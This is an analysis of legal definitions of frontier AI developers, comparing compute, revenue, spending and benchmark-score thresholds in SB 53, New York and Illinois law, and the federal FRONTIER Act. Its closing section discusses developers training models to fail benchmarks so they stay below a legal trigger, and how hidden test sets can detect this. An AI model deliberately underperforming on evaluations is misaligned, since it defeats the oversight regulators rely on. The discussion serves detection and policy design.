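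Suppose the original model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and Airbnb's fine-tuning took 10^22, less than a ten-thousandth as much. The fine-tuned model is a frontier model, because its total compute includes the original run. Whether Airbnb is a frontier developer depends on which compute it "has used":

- **Cumulative reading.** Airbnb has trained a model whose total is above 10^26, so it is a frontier developer. Curl thinks the statute seems to support this.
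- **Own-compute reading.** Airbnb itself used only 10^22 FLOP, so it is not.

The words "the person has used" favour the second reading, because they would add little if training any part of a frontier model were enough. The need to cover unfinished training runs, which a supporter of the cumulative reading could point to, explains "intends to use" but not "has used".

The Assembly committee's analysis also supports the own-compute reading. It describes a frontier developer as someone who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to the level of compute" needed to reach the threshold. Airbnb would not need such access to fine-tune Qwen. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the model's compute count as cumulative, which is compatible with a separate test for the developer.

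New York copied California's wording, but the engrossed Illinois bill defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" and leaves out the phrase about what the person has used. A company in Airbnb's position therefore has a weaker textual defence in Illinois, though Latham & Watkins may be right that the difference is immaterial.

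Both readings have drawbacks. The cumulative reading would cover companies that have nothing to do with advancing AI, and would require them to know the original model's training compute, which its developer may not have published. Curl notes that Alibaba did not disclose Qwen's. The own-compute reading needs only the company's own records, but Curl warns that it could let AI companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI build near-frontier products on open-weight models with little oversight. It could also leave a frontier model with no frontier developer. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company has used more than 10^26 itself.

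Curl's solution is to count the cumulative total but cover only companies with a substantial AI development business, such as Google and Microsoft. This would exclude Airbnb, but companies could dispute what counts as "substantial". A numerical floor would be simpler. The law could count the original compute only if the second company used at least a set amount itself, as SB 1047 did with its 3 × 10^25 threshold for fine-tuning. Airbnb could then check its status from its own records, and the company that added 5 × 10^25 would be covered.

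Curl also proposes counting a teacher model's compute when a developer distils it into a smaller one. Neither law does this now that New York has repealed its distillation clause. A developer that trains a teacher above 10^26 FLOP is still a frontier developer, but the student is not a frontier model if its own training compute stays below that threshold. The developer could keep the teacher private and sell the student without publishing a transparency report.

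### Proving revenue

Revenue is easy to check for a listed company, because it publishes audited accounts. The main complication is that revenue is measured by calendar year, so a company whose financial year ends in June has to combine parts of two financial years. A regulator can do this roughly from quarterly reports.

A company that files to go public becomes almost as easy to check. Its filing must contain audited accounts, usually for two or three years, so Anthropic's filing in October 2026 should give regulators official figures in place of press reports. There was already little doubt that Anthropic's revenue exceeded the $500 million threshold, but such a filing could settle the question for a company with revenue close to it.

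Most private companies in the United States don't publish accounts, but they often give reporters an annualised figure, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For the fast-growing developer in the example, that figure would be almost $900 million, while the total that counts under the law was $396 million. A regulator would need the company's audited accounts or, failing those, its tax returns and customer contracts.

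Even with complete accounts, it may be unclear whether a developer near the revenue threshold counts as large. Suppose customers pay a cloud company $600 million for access to a laboratory's model, and the cloud company keeps a fifth. The laboratory is large if its revenue is the full $600 million, but not if it is only the $480 million the laboratory received. Under accounting standards, the correct figure depends on who controls the service before the customer gets it, which depends on the contract.

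None of the three laws requires a developer to report its revenue. SB 53 has no registration requirement. New York's disclosure statement, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, which would help the state identify affiliates. The state's new office for frontier AI, part of the Department of Financial Services, decides what else the statement must include and could add revenue. But only large frontier developers have to file, so a company that believes it is below the threshold would not file.

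### When a developer denies crossing 10^26

A dispute about compute would be harder to resolve. SB 53 does not require developers to include training compute in their transparency reports, and it gives no agency the power to demand it. The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for a fine and seek its records in court, but first needs enough evidence to bring the case. The available estimates for a model like GPT-5 would be weak evidence, because the model could fall on either side of the compute threshold.

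Employees could provide better evidence. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations to the attorney general. That group may not include an engineer who runs the training cluster and knows the compute total, and a late amendment removed contractors from it. The protection also applies only if the company is a frontier developer, which the company would be denying. California's general whistleblower law would still protect an employee who had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the law.

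New York has stronger tools. Its office can make rules to implement the Act and can consider additional reporting requirements. It could use these powers to ask developers for compute totals, though a company that denied being a frontier developer might argue that the rules did not apply to it. The office can also hold a hearing and fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file a disclosure statement. A year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company large enough to have to file. The public list of companies that have filed may be more useful than the fine, because competitors and journalists can see who is missing.

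A dispute is more likely to be about one model from a company that accepts it is a large frontier developer. Illinois's engrossed bill has the best mechanism for this case, which is an audit. The auditor has to know which models were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to decide whether the company has published reports for all its frontier models. The bill entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which should include the compute records. The audit would not catch a company that denies having any frontier model, because that company would not hire an auditor.

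### California's review of the definitions

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The legislature removed this power in the September 2025 amendments. Instead, the Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Under the final text the department can only advise, although Curl writes that it can update the definition.

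No California agency can issue a binding rule to settle the Airbnb question of whether the original developer's compute counts. SB 53 authorises regulations only on federal incident-reporting rules that could substitute for the state's own. New York's office has broader rulemaking power, so it may be the first to decide the question.

California's process will be slow. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025, became law that September and took effect the following January. At the same pace, a recommendation made in January 2027 would change the law in January 2028. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the number of models trained above 10^26 FLOP will roughly double in 2027. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* questions whether a yearly review can keep a fixed threshold in line with capability.

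In comments to the group whose report shaped SB 53, Arnold and Bernardo (2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*) asked for definitions that officials could update quickly and easily. They also preferred compute thresholds to tests of the developer for the time being. The legislature used both kinds of test and kept for itself the power to change them.

The California Department of Technology invited anyone to comment on each of the three definitions through an online form and considered only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026. It reserved the right to publish the comments with their authors' names and told people not to include confidential or proprietary information. The department therefore could not expect developers to send unpublished compute totals or revenue figures, which would show how many companies are near each threshold. California's register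 of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report from the department in August 2026.

The department can recommend more than new numerical thresholds and, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, can propose criteria based on capability. Revenue does fairly well on advance notice, simplicity and outside verification, which the department must consider. But under the statute, the definition of a large frontier developer should also cover "well-resourced" ones, and a laboratory with billions from investors and no customers clearly has resources. The department could recommend counting capital raised or AI development spending alongside revenue, which would bring such a laboratory into the upper tier.

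## The FRONTIER Act and other US federal plans: spending on AI development

A test based on AI spending can cover a company that has investors but no customers. Safe Superintelligence, for example, would fall in the lower tier of the state laws because it has no revenue. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment by Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposed such a test. Ball had argued against compute thresholds the year before. In July 2026, six members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that combines a spending test with revenue and training compute.

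### Why regulate the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that much of the risk at the frontier comes from how a company behaves, not from any one model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Risk can also come from combining models. A capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology could work with a weaker model that has it, and the weaker model might fall below any threshold.

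Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is closer to banking than to drugmaking, because developers have to keep defending a widely used model against new attacks. Nothing a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory makes that drug more dangerous, so US regulators approve drugs one at a time. But a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's own controls fail, so much of US financial law regulates the institution.

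Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify which changes create one. A law that covers the company could instead require regular reports on any major new capability in any of its systems.

These are good arguments for imposing duties on the whole company, but they don't show that spending should decide which companies have those duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a law could select companies by training compute and then regulate everything those companies do. They favor a spending test mainly because it would need less updating. They count five to ten frontier companies in the United States and expect that group to change much more slowly than the models. A spending test is also easier for legislators without technical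 training to follow.

They are wary of using dangerous capabilities as the trigger for regulation, because developers would then have a reason not to look for such capabilities.

### One billion dollars a year

Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and they suggest that legislators could instead count only spending on computing, or combine the two measures.

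Including planned spending removes the delay in a test that looks only at past years, so a new laboratory with a $2 billion budget would be covered in its first year. But evidence of planned spending would have to come from budgets and board papers, which are easier to revise than accounts.

The sample law counts only work aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. This excludes a bank's fraud-detection software, but whether other work counts depends on its "express or foreseeable aim", so a company that makes coding assistants could argue that its aim is narrower.

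Ball and Ramakrishnan answer two objections. One is that a developer could divide its spending among several companies to keep each below the threshold. They reply convincingly that US law already has ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking regulation, and that an attempt to split up a company would be obvious because there are so few at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to the other objection, which is that cheap models may become dangerous too. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a test that covers only big spenders would miss most of the developers responsible. Newsom made a similar objection to SB 1047's thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a separate law for companies behind the frontier could work only while there were few of them, and that strict limits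 on using or possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work. They are more confident that society should invest heavily in making critical infrastructure resilient, and that the biggest developers would still need rules of their own.

Ball objects to compute thresholds because companies try to reduce their costs even without a law, but this objection also applies to research spending. This spending is harder to cut than the compute for one training run, because it includes salaries, data and failed experiments. However, developers are trying to automate AI research, and if they succeed, a company may be able to reach the frontier for much less than $1 billion a year.

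Other proposals would rely less on spending. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) write a definition based on capabilities and update it over time. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would combine thresholds for compute, computing cost, test results, revenue and research spending. It would exempt start-ups and very small companies, using cutoffs for revenue or research spending.

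### The three tiers of H.R. 9925

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and gives 23 July as the date the bill was referred to committee.

The lowest tier covers any frontier developer, which the bill defines by the same 10^26 compute threshold as the state laws. The two higher tiers add revenue and spending tests, and only cover developers that meet both.

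| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, register with the government, and report risks from internal use, normally every three months |
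| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a government-licensed organisation to assess continuously whether the developer's safeguards are adequate |

Developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Those in the lowest tier would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas SB 53 has no fines for smaller frontier developers. The Secretary of Commerce could also order any frontier developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Wrongly placing a developer in the lowest tier would therefore matter less than it does under the state laws.

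Because every tier depends on the compute threshold, a company that spent $50 billion on AI but never started a training run above 10^26 FLOP would have no duties. A large developer's framework also only has to cover its frontier models. Anthropic has said that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, so those models could fall outside the framework. The government would still need compute totals that developers rarely publish. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step, but warn that it keeps some of the drawbacks of a compute threshold.

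The dollar thresholds are three-year totals, so they are lower than they look. One billion dollars over 36 months is about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure, and $10 billion is about $3.3 billion a year. Epoch AI's estimates put OpenAI's spending on computing for research and training at about $14 billion in 2024 and 2025 together, which exceeds the $10 billion threshold even without counting salaries.

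The bill recalculates these totals on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company changes tier much sooner than under a calendar-year test. The developer in the earlier example, whose revenue grows by 20% a month from $10 million in January 2027, would not become large under SB 53 until 2029. Under H.R. 9925, it would pass the revenue minimum by 1 May 2027, after which its status would depend on its spending. A newly large developer has at least 90 days to publish its framework, arrange an audit and register.

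### A laboratory with $60 million in revenue

The sponsors' earlier proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, used revenue thresholds. The draft was released on 4 June and defined a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Even an ordinary frontier developer needed more than $50 million, a condition that FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes is absent from the state laws. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Rep. Scott Peters, a sponsor of both texts, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with helping to improve the draft.

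A hypothetical laboratory has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Over three years, it has earned $60 million and spent $2 billion on AI development. Under H.R. 9925, it is a large frontier developer because it meets both tests. Under a $500 million annual revenue test, it would stay in the lower tier even if it had earned the whole $60 million in one year.

The table compares this laboratory with three others that have also trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. We assume that each company's revenue and spending stay constant from year to year, and that all its spending fits both definitions of AI development.

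| Revenue and AI spending over three years | H.R. 9925 | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual AI spending above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million and $2 billion | Large | Not large | Not covered |
| Nothing and $5 billion | Lowest tier | Not large | Covered |
| $2.4 billion and $900 million | Lowest tier | Large | Not covered |
| $20 billion and $12 billion | Very large | Large | Covered |

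The second company has spent more than twice as much as the first, but it avoids the framework, the audit and the registration because the large tier requires revenue as well as spending, and it has no sales. The revenue minimum does little to protect small firms, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is not small. Dropping the minimum from the large tier would bring in companies like Safe Superintelligence without affecting ordinary start-ups.

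The minimum also delays coverage for companies that start selling late. If the first laboratory spent evenly, it reached $1 billion after 18 months. If it started selling only in the last six months, at $10 million a month, it passed $50 million in sales at the end of the third year. For the 18 months in between, it had the duties of the lowest tier despite having spent at least $1 billion.

Interest could close much of this gap if it counts as revenue, which the bill, like the state laws, leaves unclear. A laboratory that raised $2 billion and spent it evenly over three years would earn about $150 million in total interest at 5%, enough to pass the $50 million minimum even if it had no customers.

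The third company could stop publishing a safety framework if the federal bill, H.R. 9925, became law. It earns $800 million a year, so California treats it as large, but it is in the lowest federal tier. The bill would bar states from imposing their own rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports, and its official summary names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets.

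### What counts as AI development spending

H.R. 9925 counts spending "attributable to" AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. This is much broader than the cost tests in SB 1047 and New York's first RAISE Act, which counted only computing costs. Salaries, training data, failed runs and experiments all seem to count. The list does not include marketing or the cost of running a finished model for customers.

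The definition covers all AI, not just general-purpose models. A carmaker's spending on driver assistance would count towards its total, although the total would matter only if the carmaker also trained a frontier model. This definition is simpler than Ball and Ramakrishnan's because nobody has to judge the purpose of each project.

Because spending on security and evaluation counts toward the total, a developer that has spent $990 million could enter the large tier by spending another $10 million on safety tests. Few companies are likely to skimp on testing for that reason, but excluding those costs would remove the incentive to do so and barely change the totals.

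The bill counts only amounts paid or incurred "in interstate or foreign commerce". It is unclear whether a Chinese developer's payments to engineers in Hangzhou are part of American foreign commerce. If they are not, a foreign company could sell a frontier model in the United States while most of its development spending went uncounted.

The other problem is the definition of an affiliate, whose revenue and spending count towards the developer's. The definition covers control "through an intermediary" but does not mention direct control. Read literally, it leaves out a parent company that owns a laboratory directly. A draft federal statute by Ball covers both direct and indirect control. A court might read H.R. 9925 the same way, but Congress could fix the problem by adding a word.

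### Dividing shared costs

Accountants can easily assign some costs. The salary of a researcher who only trains models is spending on AI development, and so is the rent on a cluster used only for training. Shared costs are harder to assign, such as the cost of chips used to train models at night and to run them for customers during the day.

The usual method is to divide a shared cost according to some measure of use. The natural measure is chip-hours for chips and working time for engineers. The choice of method can determine which tier a company falls into.

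For example, a company pays $1.6 billion over three years to rent a cluster, and $150 million to staff who work only on AI development. Training takes 50% of the available chip-hours, serving customers takes 40%, and the chips are idle for the other 10%.

- **Idle time excluded.** Half the rent counts, or $800 million. With salaries, the total is $950 million and the company is below the threshold.
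- **Idle time shared.** Training accounts for five ninths of the hours in use, so $889 million of the rent counts. The total is $1.04 billion and the company is above it.

Both methods are defensible, and the bill does not choose between them. A regulation could require companies to allocate idle time in proportion to use. It should also require them to keep the same method from year to year, so that a company near the threshold can't switch methods to lower its total.

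Another problem is that the bill may not count the cost of chips over the years they are used. Suppose a company buys $1.5 billion of chips in January 2027 and expects to use them for five years. It would normally capitalise the purchase, which means recording it as an asset and spreading the cost, in this case at $300 million a year. The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred" whether or not they are capitalised, so the whole purchase seems to count at once, except for any share for serving customers, which the company would have to forecast. On 1 February 2030 the purchase drops out of the 36-month period, although the chips may still be training models.

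A spending test, like a revenue test, needs a rule for payments between companies in the same group. Suppose a laboratory pays its parent's cloud business $600 million for computing that costs the parent $400 million to provide. Adding the two companies' spending gives $1 billion, but the group paid only $400 million to outsiders.

### What tax and securities records can prove

Companies listed in the United States report their total research and development expense, and auditors check it. For a company that works only on AI, this total is a good first estimate of the spending figure in the bill. Accounting rules generally put the cost of serving paying customers under a separate heading, so the total already excludes it. A company's filing to go public includes the same information.

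The research spending figure is much less useful for a company like Amazon or Microsoft, which develops many other products. It may also leave out AI chips that the company has bought but not yet written off. A regulator would need internal project accounts to separate AI spending from the rest. However, the largest technology companies probably spend so much on AI that the exact split would not affect their tier.

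When private companies sell shares to investors, they commonly file a notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission stating how much they have raised. These notices help set an upper limit on how much cash a company could have spent. A laboratory that has raised $700 million, earned $60 million and borrowed nothing cannot have spent $1 billion in cash. It might still have incurred $1 billion in costs if it paid its researchers or its cloud provider partly in shares.

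Tax records contain more detail, but they cover different spending. The federal research tax credit covers wages, some supplies and rented computing. It excludes chips that a company buys outright and research done abroad, so the amount claimed can fall well short of the total in the bill. The deduction for research costs is broader, but it includes ordinary software development. Tax returns are also confidential, so the Commerce Department could not normally get them from the tax authorities without the company's consent or a specific legal exception.

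Tax and securities records are therefore best for showing that a company is clearly above or below a threshold. Close cases would require invoices, payroll records and chip-use logs. They would also require monthly accounts, because the 36-month period can end partway through a financial quarter.

The bill's registration statement, which resembles New York's, does not require any of this, and only large developers file one. A company that thinks it has spent $950 million would not have to show anybody its calculation. Congress could close this gap by requiring every frontier developer to confidentially declare its three-year revenue and spending.

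### A power to raise the thresholds but not lower them

H.R. 9925 would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds. This conflicts with the bill's requirement that each threshold cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, exclude those that do not, and account for more efficient algorithms and hardware. Greater efficiency lets developers build the same capability with less compute and money, which may be a reason to lower a threshold. If dangerous models were trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the Under Secretary could only ask Congress to act.

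Raising a threshold removes duties and lowering it imposes them, so legislators may reasonably want to keep the power to lower it for themselves. A 2025 federal bill went further by requiring Congress to approve any change to its definition of covered models by joint resolution, although the Secretary of Energy could propose a new one, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. As a compromise, a law could let the Under Secretary lower a threshold temporarily while Congress considered the change.

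### The proposals of late 2026

Three newer proposals would give the federal government stronger powers, but their scope is less clear. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. They describe all three as covering advanced or frontier AI but give no compute, revenue or spending threshold for any of them.

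Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill. Unlike H.R. 9925, the revised bill would not override stronger state laws. These changes are large enough that it may also have dropped the $1 billion and $10 billion tests.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Schiff's announcement of 3 December, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the Act's target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Advanced and dangerous are different standards, since a cheap specialised model can be dangerous without being advanced. A licensing law also needs a test for individual models, because if it used only the developer's spending, a company like Google would need approval for every small model it released.

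The SAFE AI Act began as an outline, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before internal as well as external deployment, so the draft would cover models that a laboratory kept for its own use. It would also let CAISI limit the growth of a developer's capabilities or the inputs to its frontier models. Those limits would apply while a model was still in development, so a developer would need to know early whether the law covered it. The developer could learn this in time from a test based on planned compute or spending, but not from one based on the finished model's scores.

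### How the White House chooses models to review

Federal agencies already conduct voluntary reviews of new frontier models before release. President Trump set up these reviews by executive order days before the Great American AI Act draft appeared in June, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call.

The reviews seem to have become less voluntary since then. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the administration regularly blocks releases based on "unspecified criteria". ARI wants Congress to legislate, so it has a reason to stress the lack of rules. But Hashim and colleagues also write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

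If ARI is right, the review has no public threshold for compute, spending or capability. Officials can then review a distilled or heavily post-trained model that a compute threshold would miss, and developers cannot deliberately stay just below a published limit. But developers cannot reliably tell in advance whether their models need review, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competitors alike. Officials can also review only the models they know about, so a little-known laboratory could release a capable model before the government learned of it.

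Defining who counts as a frontier developer has become more urgent. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic can be almost certain that this includes them, but a laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would need a definition to know whether it is included.

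## Benchmark scores as a trigger: Humanity's Last Exam and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A law could cover any model that reaches a published score. Such a score would measure capability more directly than compute, cost or revenue does.

None of the EU AI Act, SB 53, or the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January 2027 sets a numerical benchmark threshold. The EU Act names benchmarks as a way to judge high-impact capabilities but does not specify which tests or scores to use. Anthropic's proposed federal framework would include test results among its thresholds. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), one of the Joint Research Centre's six outside studies, describes a more detailed scheme. It would combine a model's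 results on several tests into one score and compare that score with a chosen reference model's.

A benchmark trigger can be a fixed score on one test, a fixed score on an index that combines many tests, or a maximum distance behind the best current model.

### A fixed score on one test

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a test of 2,500 questions written by specialists in dozens of subjects, because leading models already scored above 90% on popular benchmarks. The best model in the original January 2025 paper scored 8%.

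Suppose a legislature had responded by setting a trigger at 50%. On 1 April 2025, the top score on *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), a leaderboard from Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, was 18.57%. The law would have covered no model on that list. It would also have narrowly missed Google's Gemini 3, which Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* put at 48.4%. By August 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had recorded 55.5% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2, using tools.

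On these results, the trigger would have covered its first model by August 2026, or possibly earlier if the law accepted developers' own tests with tools. By contrast, the top model on the April 2025 leaderboard had almost met a 20% trigger. Nobody in early 2025 could have known how far apart those dates would be, and no evidence showed that models became dangerous at either score.

The result also depends on which questions are counted. Artificial Analysis used only the exam's 2,158 text questions, not the 342 with images. Fable 5's score of 55.5% is about 1,198 correct answers, and half of the full exam is 1,250. To reach 50% overall, the model would have had to answer about 52 of the image questions correctly, or 15% of them.

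Access to tools can affect a model's score as much. A model with a search engine can look up an obscure fact, or even find the exam's published questions and answers. If a model scores 46% without tools and 58% with them, two honest testers could disagree about whether the law covers it.

Corrections to the exam can also change a model's status. Suppose a model answers 1,200 of 2,500 questions correctly, or 48%. If the exam's makers then remove 200 questions with faulty answer keys, all of which the model got wrong, its score rises to 52%. The exam also now has a refined version, HLE-Diamond. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, and the company runs it without tools. A law that named only "Humanity's Last Exam" would leave developers unsure which version applied.

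### A score on a combined index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids dependence on one exam. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks to place models on a single scale, even if they took different tests. The index uses a formula from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, uses the same formula with a simpler fitting method and a different scale.

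The method relies on different tests having been run on many of the same models. If nearly all of those models did worse on one test than on another, the first test is harder. The fitting procedure estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best match the known scores. It uses no information about compute or release dates. Epoch AI then sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

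Two benchmarks that Epoch AI uses to explain the slope can show how this works. WeirdML tests unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract puzzles. They have the same difficulty but different slopes. Suppose Model A has taken only the first and Model B only the second. Rearranging the formula gives each model's capability:

capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

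| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test taken | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
| Difficulty | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Score | 59% | 65% |
| Estimated capability | 149.9 | 148.3 |

Model B has the higher score but the lower estimated capability, because scores on ARC-AGI rise much faster with capability. A law with a threshold of 149 would cover only Model A. But if Model A had scored three percentage points lower, its estimate would have fallen by about 1.5, to below the threshold. The same drop in score would have lowered Model B's estimate by only about 0.6.

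The Epoch Capabilities Index uses several benchmark scores for each model. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for each test's range. It also publishes a 90% interval around each estimate.

An index can rank models correctly when training compute does not. On the scale in the 2025 paper, GPT-5 at its high setting scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, although GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train. Even o3-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, scored 2.29 at its high setting. An index could also stay useful longer than any single exam, since Epoch AI can add harder tests as models master the old ones.

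No single number captures everything a model can do, as Ho and colleagues admit. On a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that uses images, the Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models worse. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its field.

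The index also changes as new results arrive, because they can shift the estimated difficulty of a test and therefore the estimated capability of a model that hasn't changed. Epoch AI may also revise the two fixed points at 130 and 150. A law would therefore have to specify a dated version of the index. Otherwise, a developer could cross the threshold because of other models' test results. The authority would also need to control the method. Google DeepMind funded the 2025 paper and employs two of its five authors, and it would be odd for a regulated company to help maintain the measure that determines which companies are regulated.

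Hobbhahn and colleagues propose an index that is easier to calculate. Their example uses MMLU-Pro for general knowledge, GPQA Diamond for graduate-level science, the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, and HumanEval for programming:

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The weights come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the combination of results along which models differ most. In a trial with 33 models, this combination accounted for 69% of the variation. Once scores were adjusted for how widely they vary on each test, the four benchmarks had almost equal weight, so a plain average would probably rank the models in nearly the same order. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a similar simplification.

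With GPT-4o as the reference model, the threshold was 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reached it, including DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model that took only about a third of the EU's compute threshold to train, so the test identified an efficient model that the compute presumption would miss. A version of Mistral Large scored 0.94 and would have reached the threshold with about 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA Diamond.

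### Distance from the best model

The EU Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a fixed score would gradually stop matching the definition. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose updating the reference model, the threshold and the choice of tests every six months. They used GPT-4o only as an example of a reference model, and by July 2025 they already considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. An ageing model that fell below the new threshold could lose its high-impact status, which the compute presumption does not allow.

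A regulator could instead cover every model that scores within a set distance of the highest-scoring one. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale. The top score was rising by 0.55 units a year, so 0.2 units was a little over four months of progress. A rule with that margin would have covered about ten models, the low end of the 10 to 20 that Erben, Negele and colleagues recommended for the EU.

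This rule would be easier to apply than Kumar and Manning's moving compute threshold, because developers usually publish the leading scores and rarely publish the compute behind them. Its weakness is that coverage depends on competitors' releases. A developer that expects to be just inside the margin could fall outside it because a rival released a better model the week before. A law could reduce this problem by fixing each model's status for six months after release.

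Like a cost test, the relative design suits duties meant for whichever developers are at the frontier, such as studying new risks. It is a poor way to decide when a model no longer needs protection against misuse, because a dangerous model is still dangerous after five better ones appear.

The margin should be measured on an index, because differences between models on a single test shrink as scores approach 100%. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark saturated when the top three models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. They judged GPQA Diamond clearly unsaturated in February 2025. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) had dropped it from its index as saturated. A statute that listed GPQA Diamond by name would have needed an amendment within about 19 months.

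### Training on the questions, and training to fail them

A model that has seen the test questions during training can repeat the answers without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Questions can enter the training data by accident, because people discuss and repost them on the web. Developers also have a commercial reason to want high scores.

A legal threshold based on benchmark scores gives some developers a reason to want low scores. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that a developer that trained its model to score poorly would damage its own reputation, since customers read the same scores. This is a good answer for a model far above the threshold, but it is less convincing for a model one point above, because a two-point drop would hardly affect sales and could spare the developer years of legal duties.

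Hidden test sets help with both problems. Suppose a model scores 70% on 500 published questions and 50% on 500 hidden ones of the same difficulty. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points, so the model has probably seen the published questions. If the scores are reversed, the developer may have trained the model to fail the published ones. The comparison would not expose a developer that made its model worse at the whole subject, although such a model would also be less useful.

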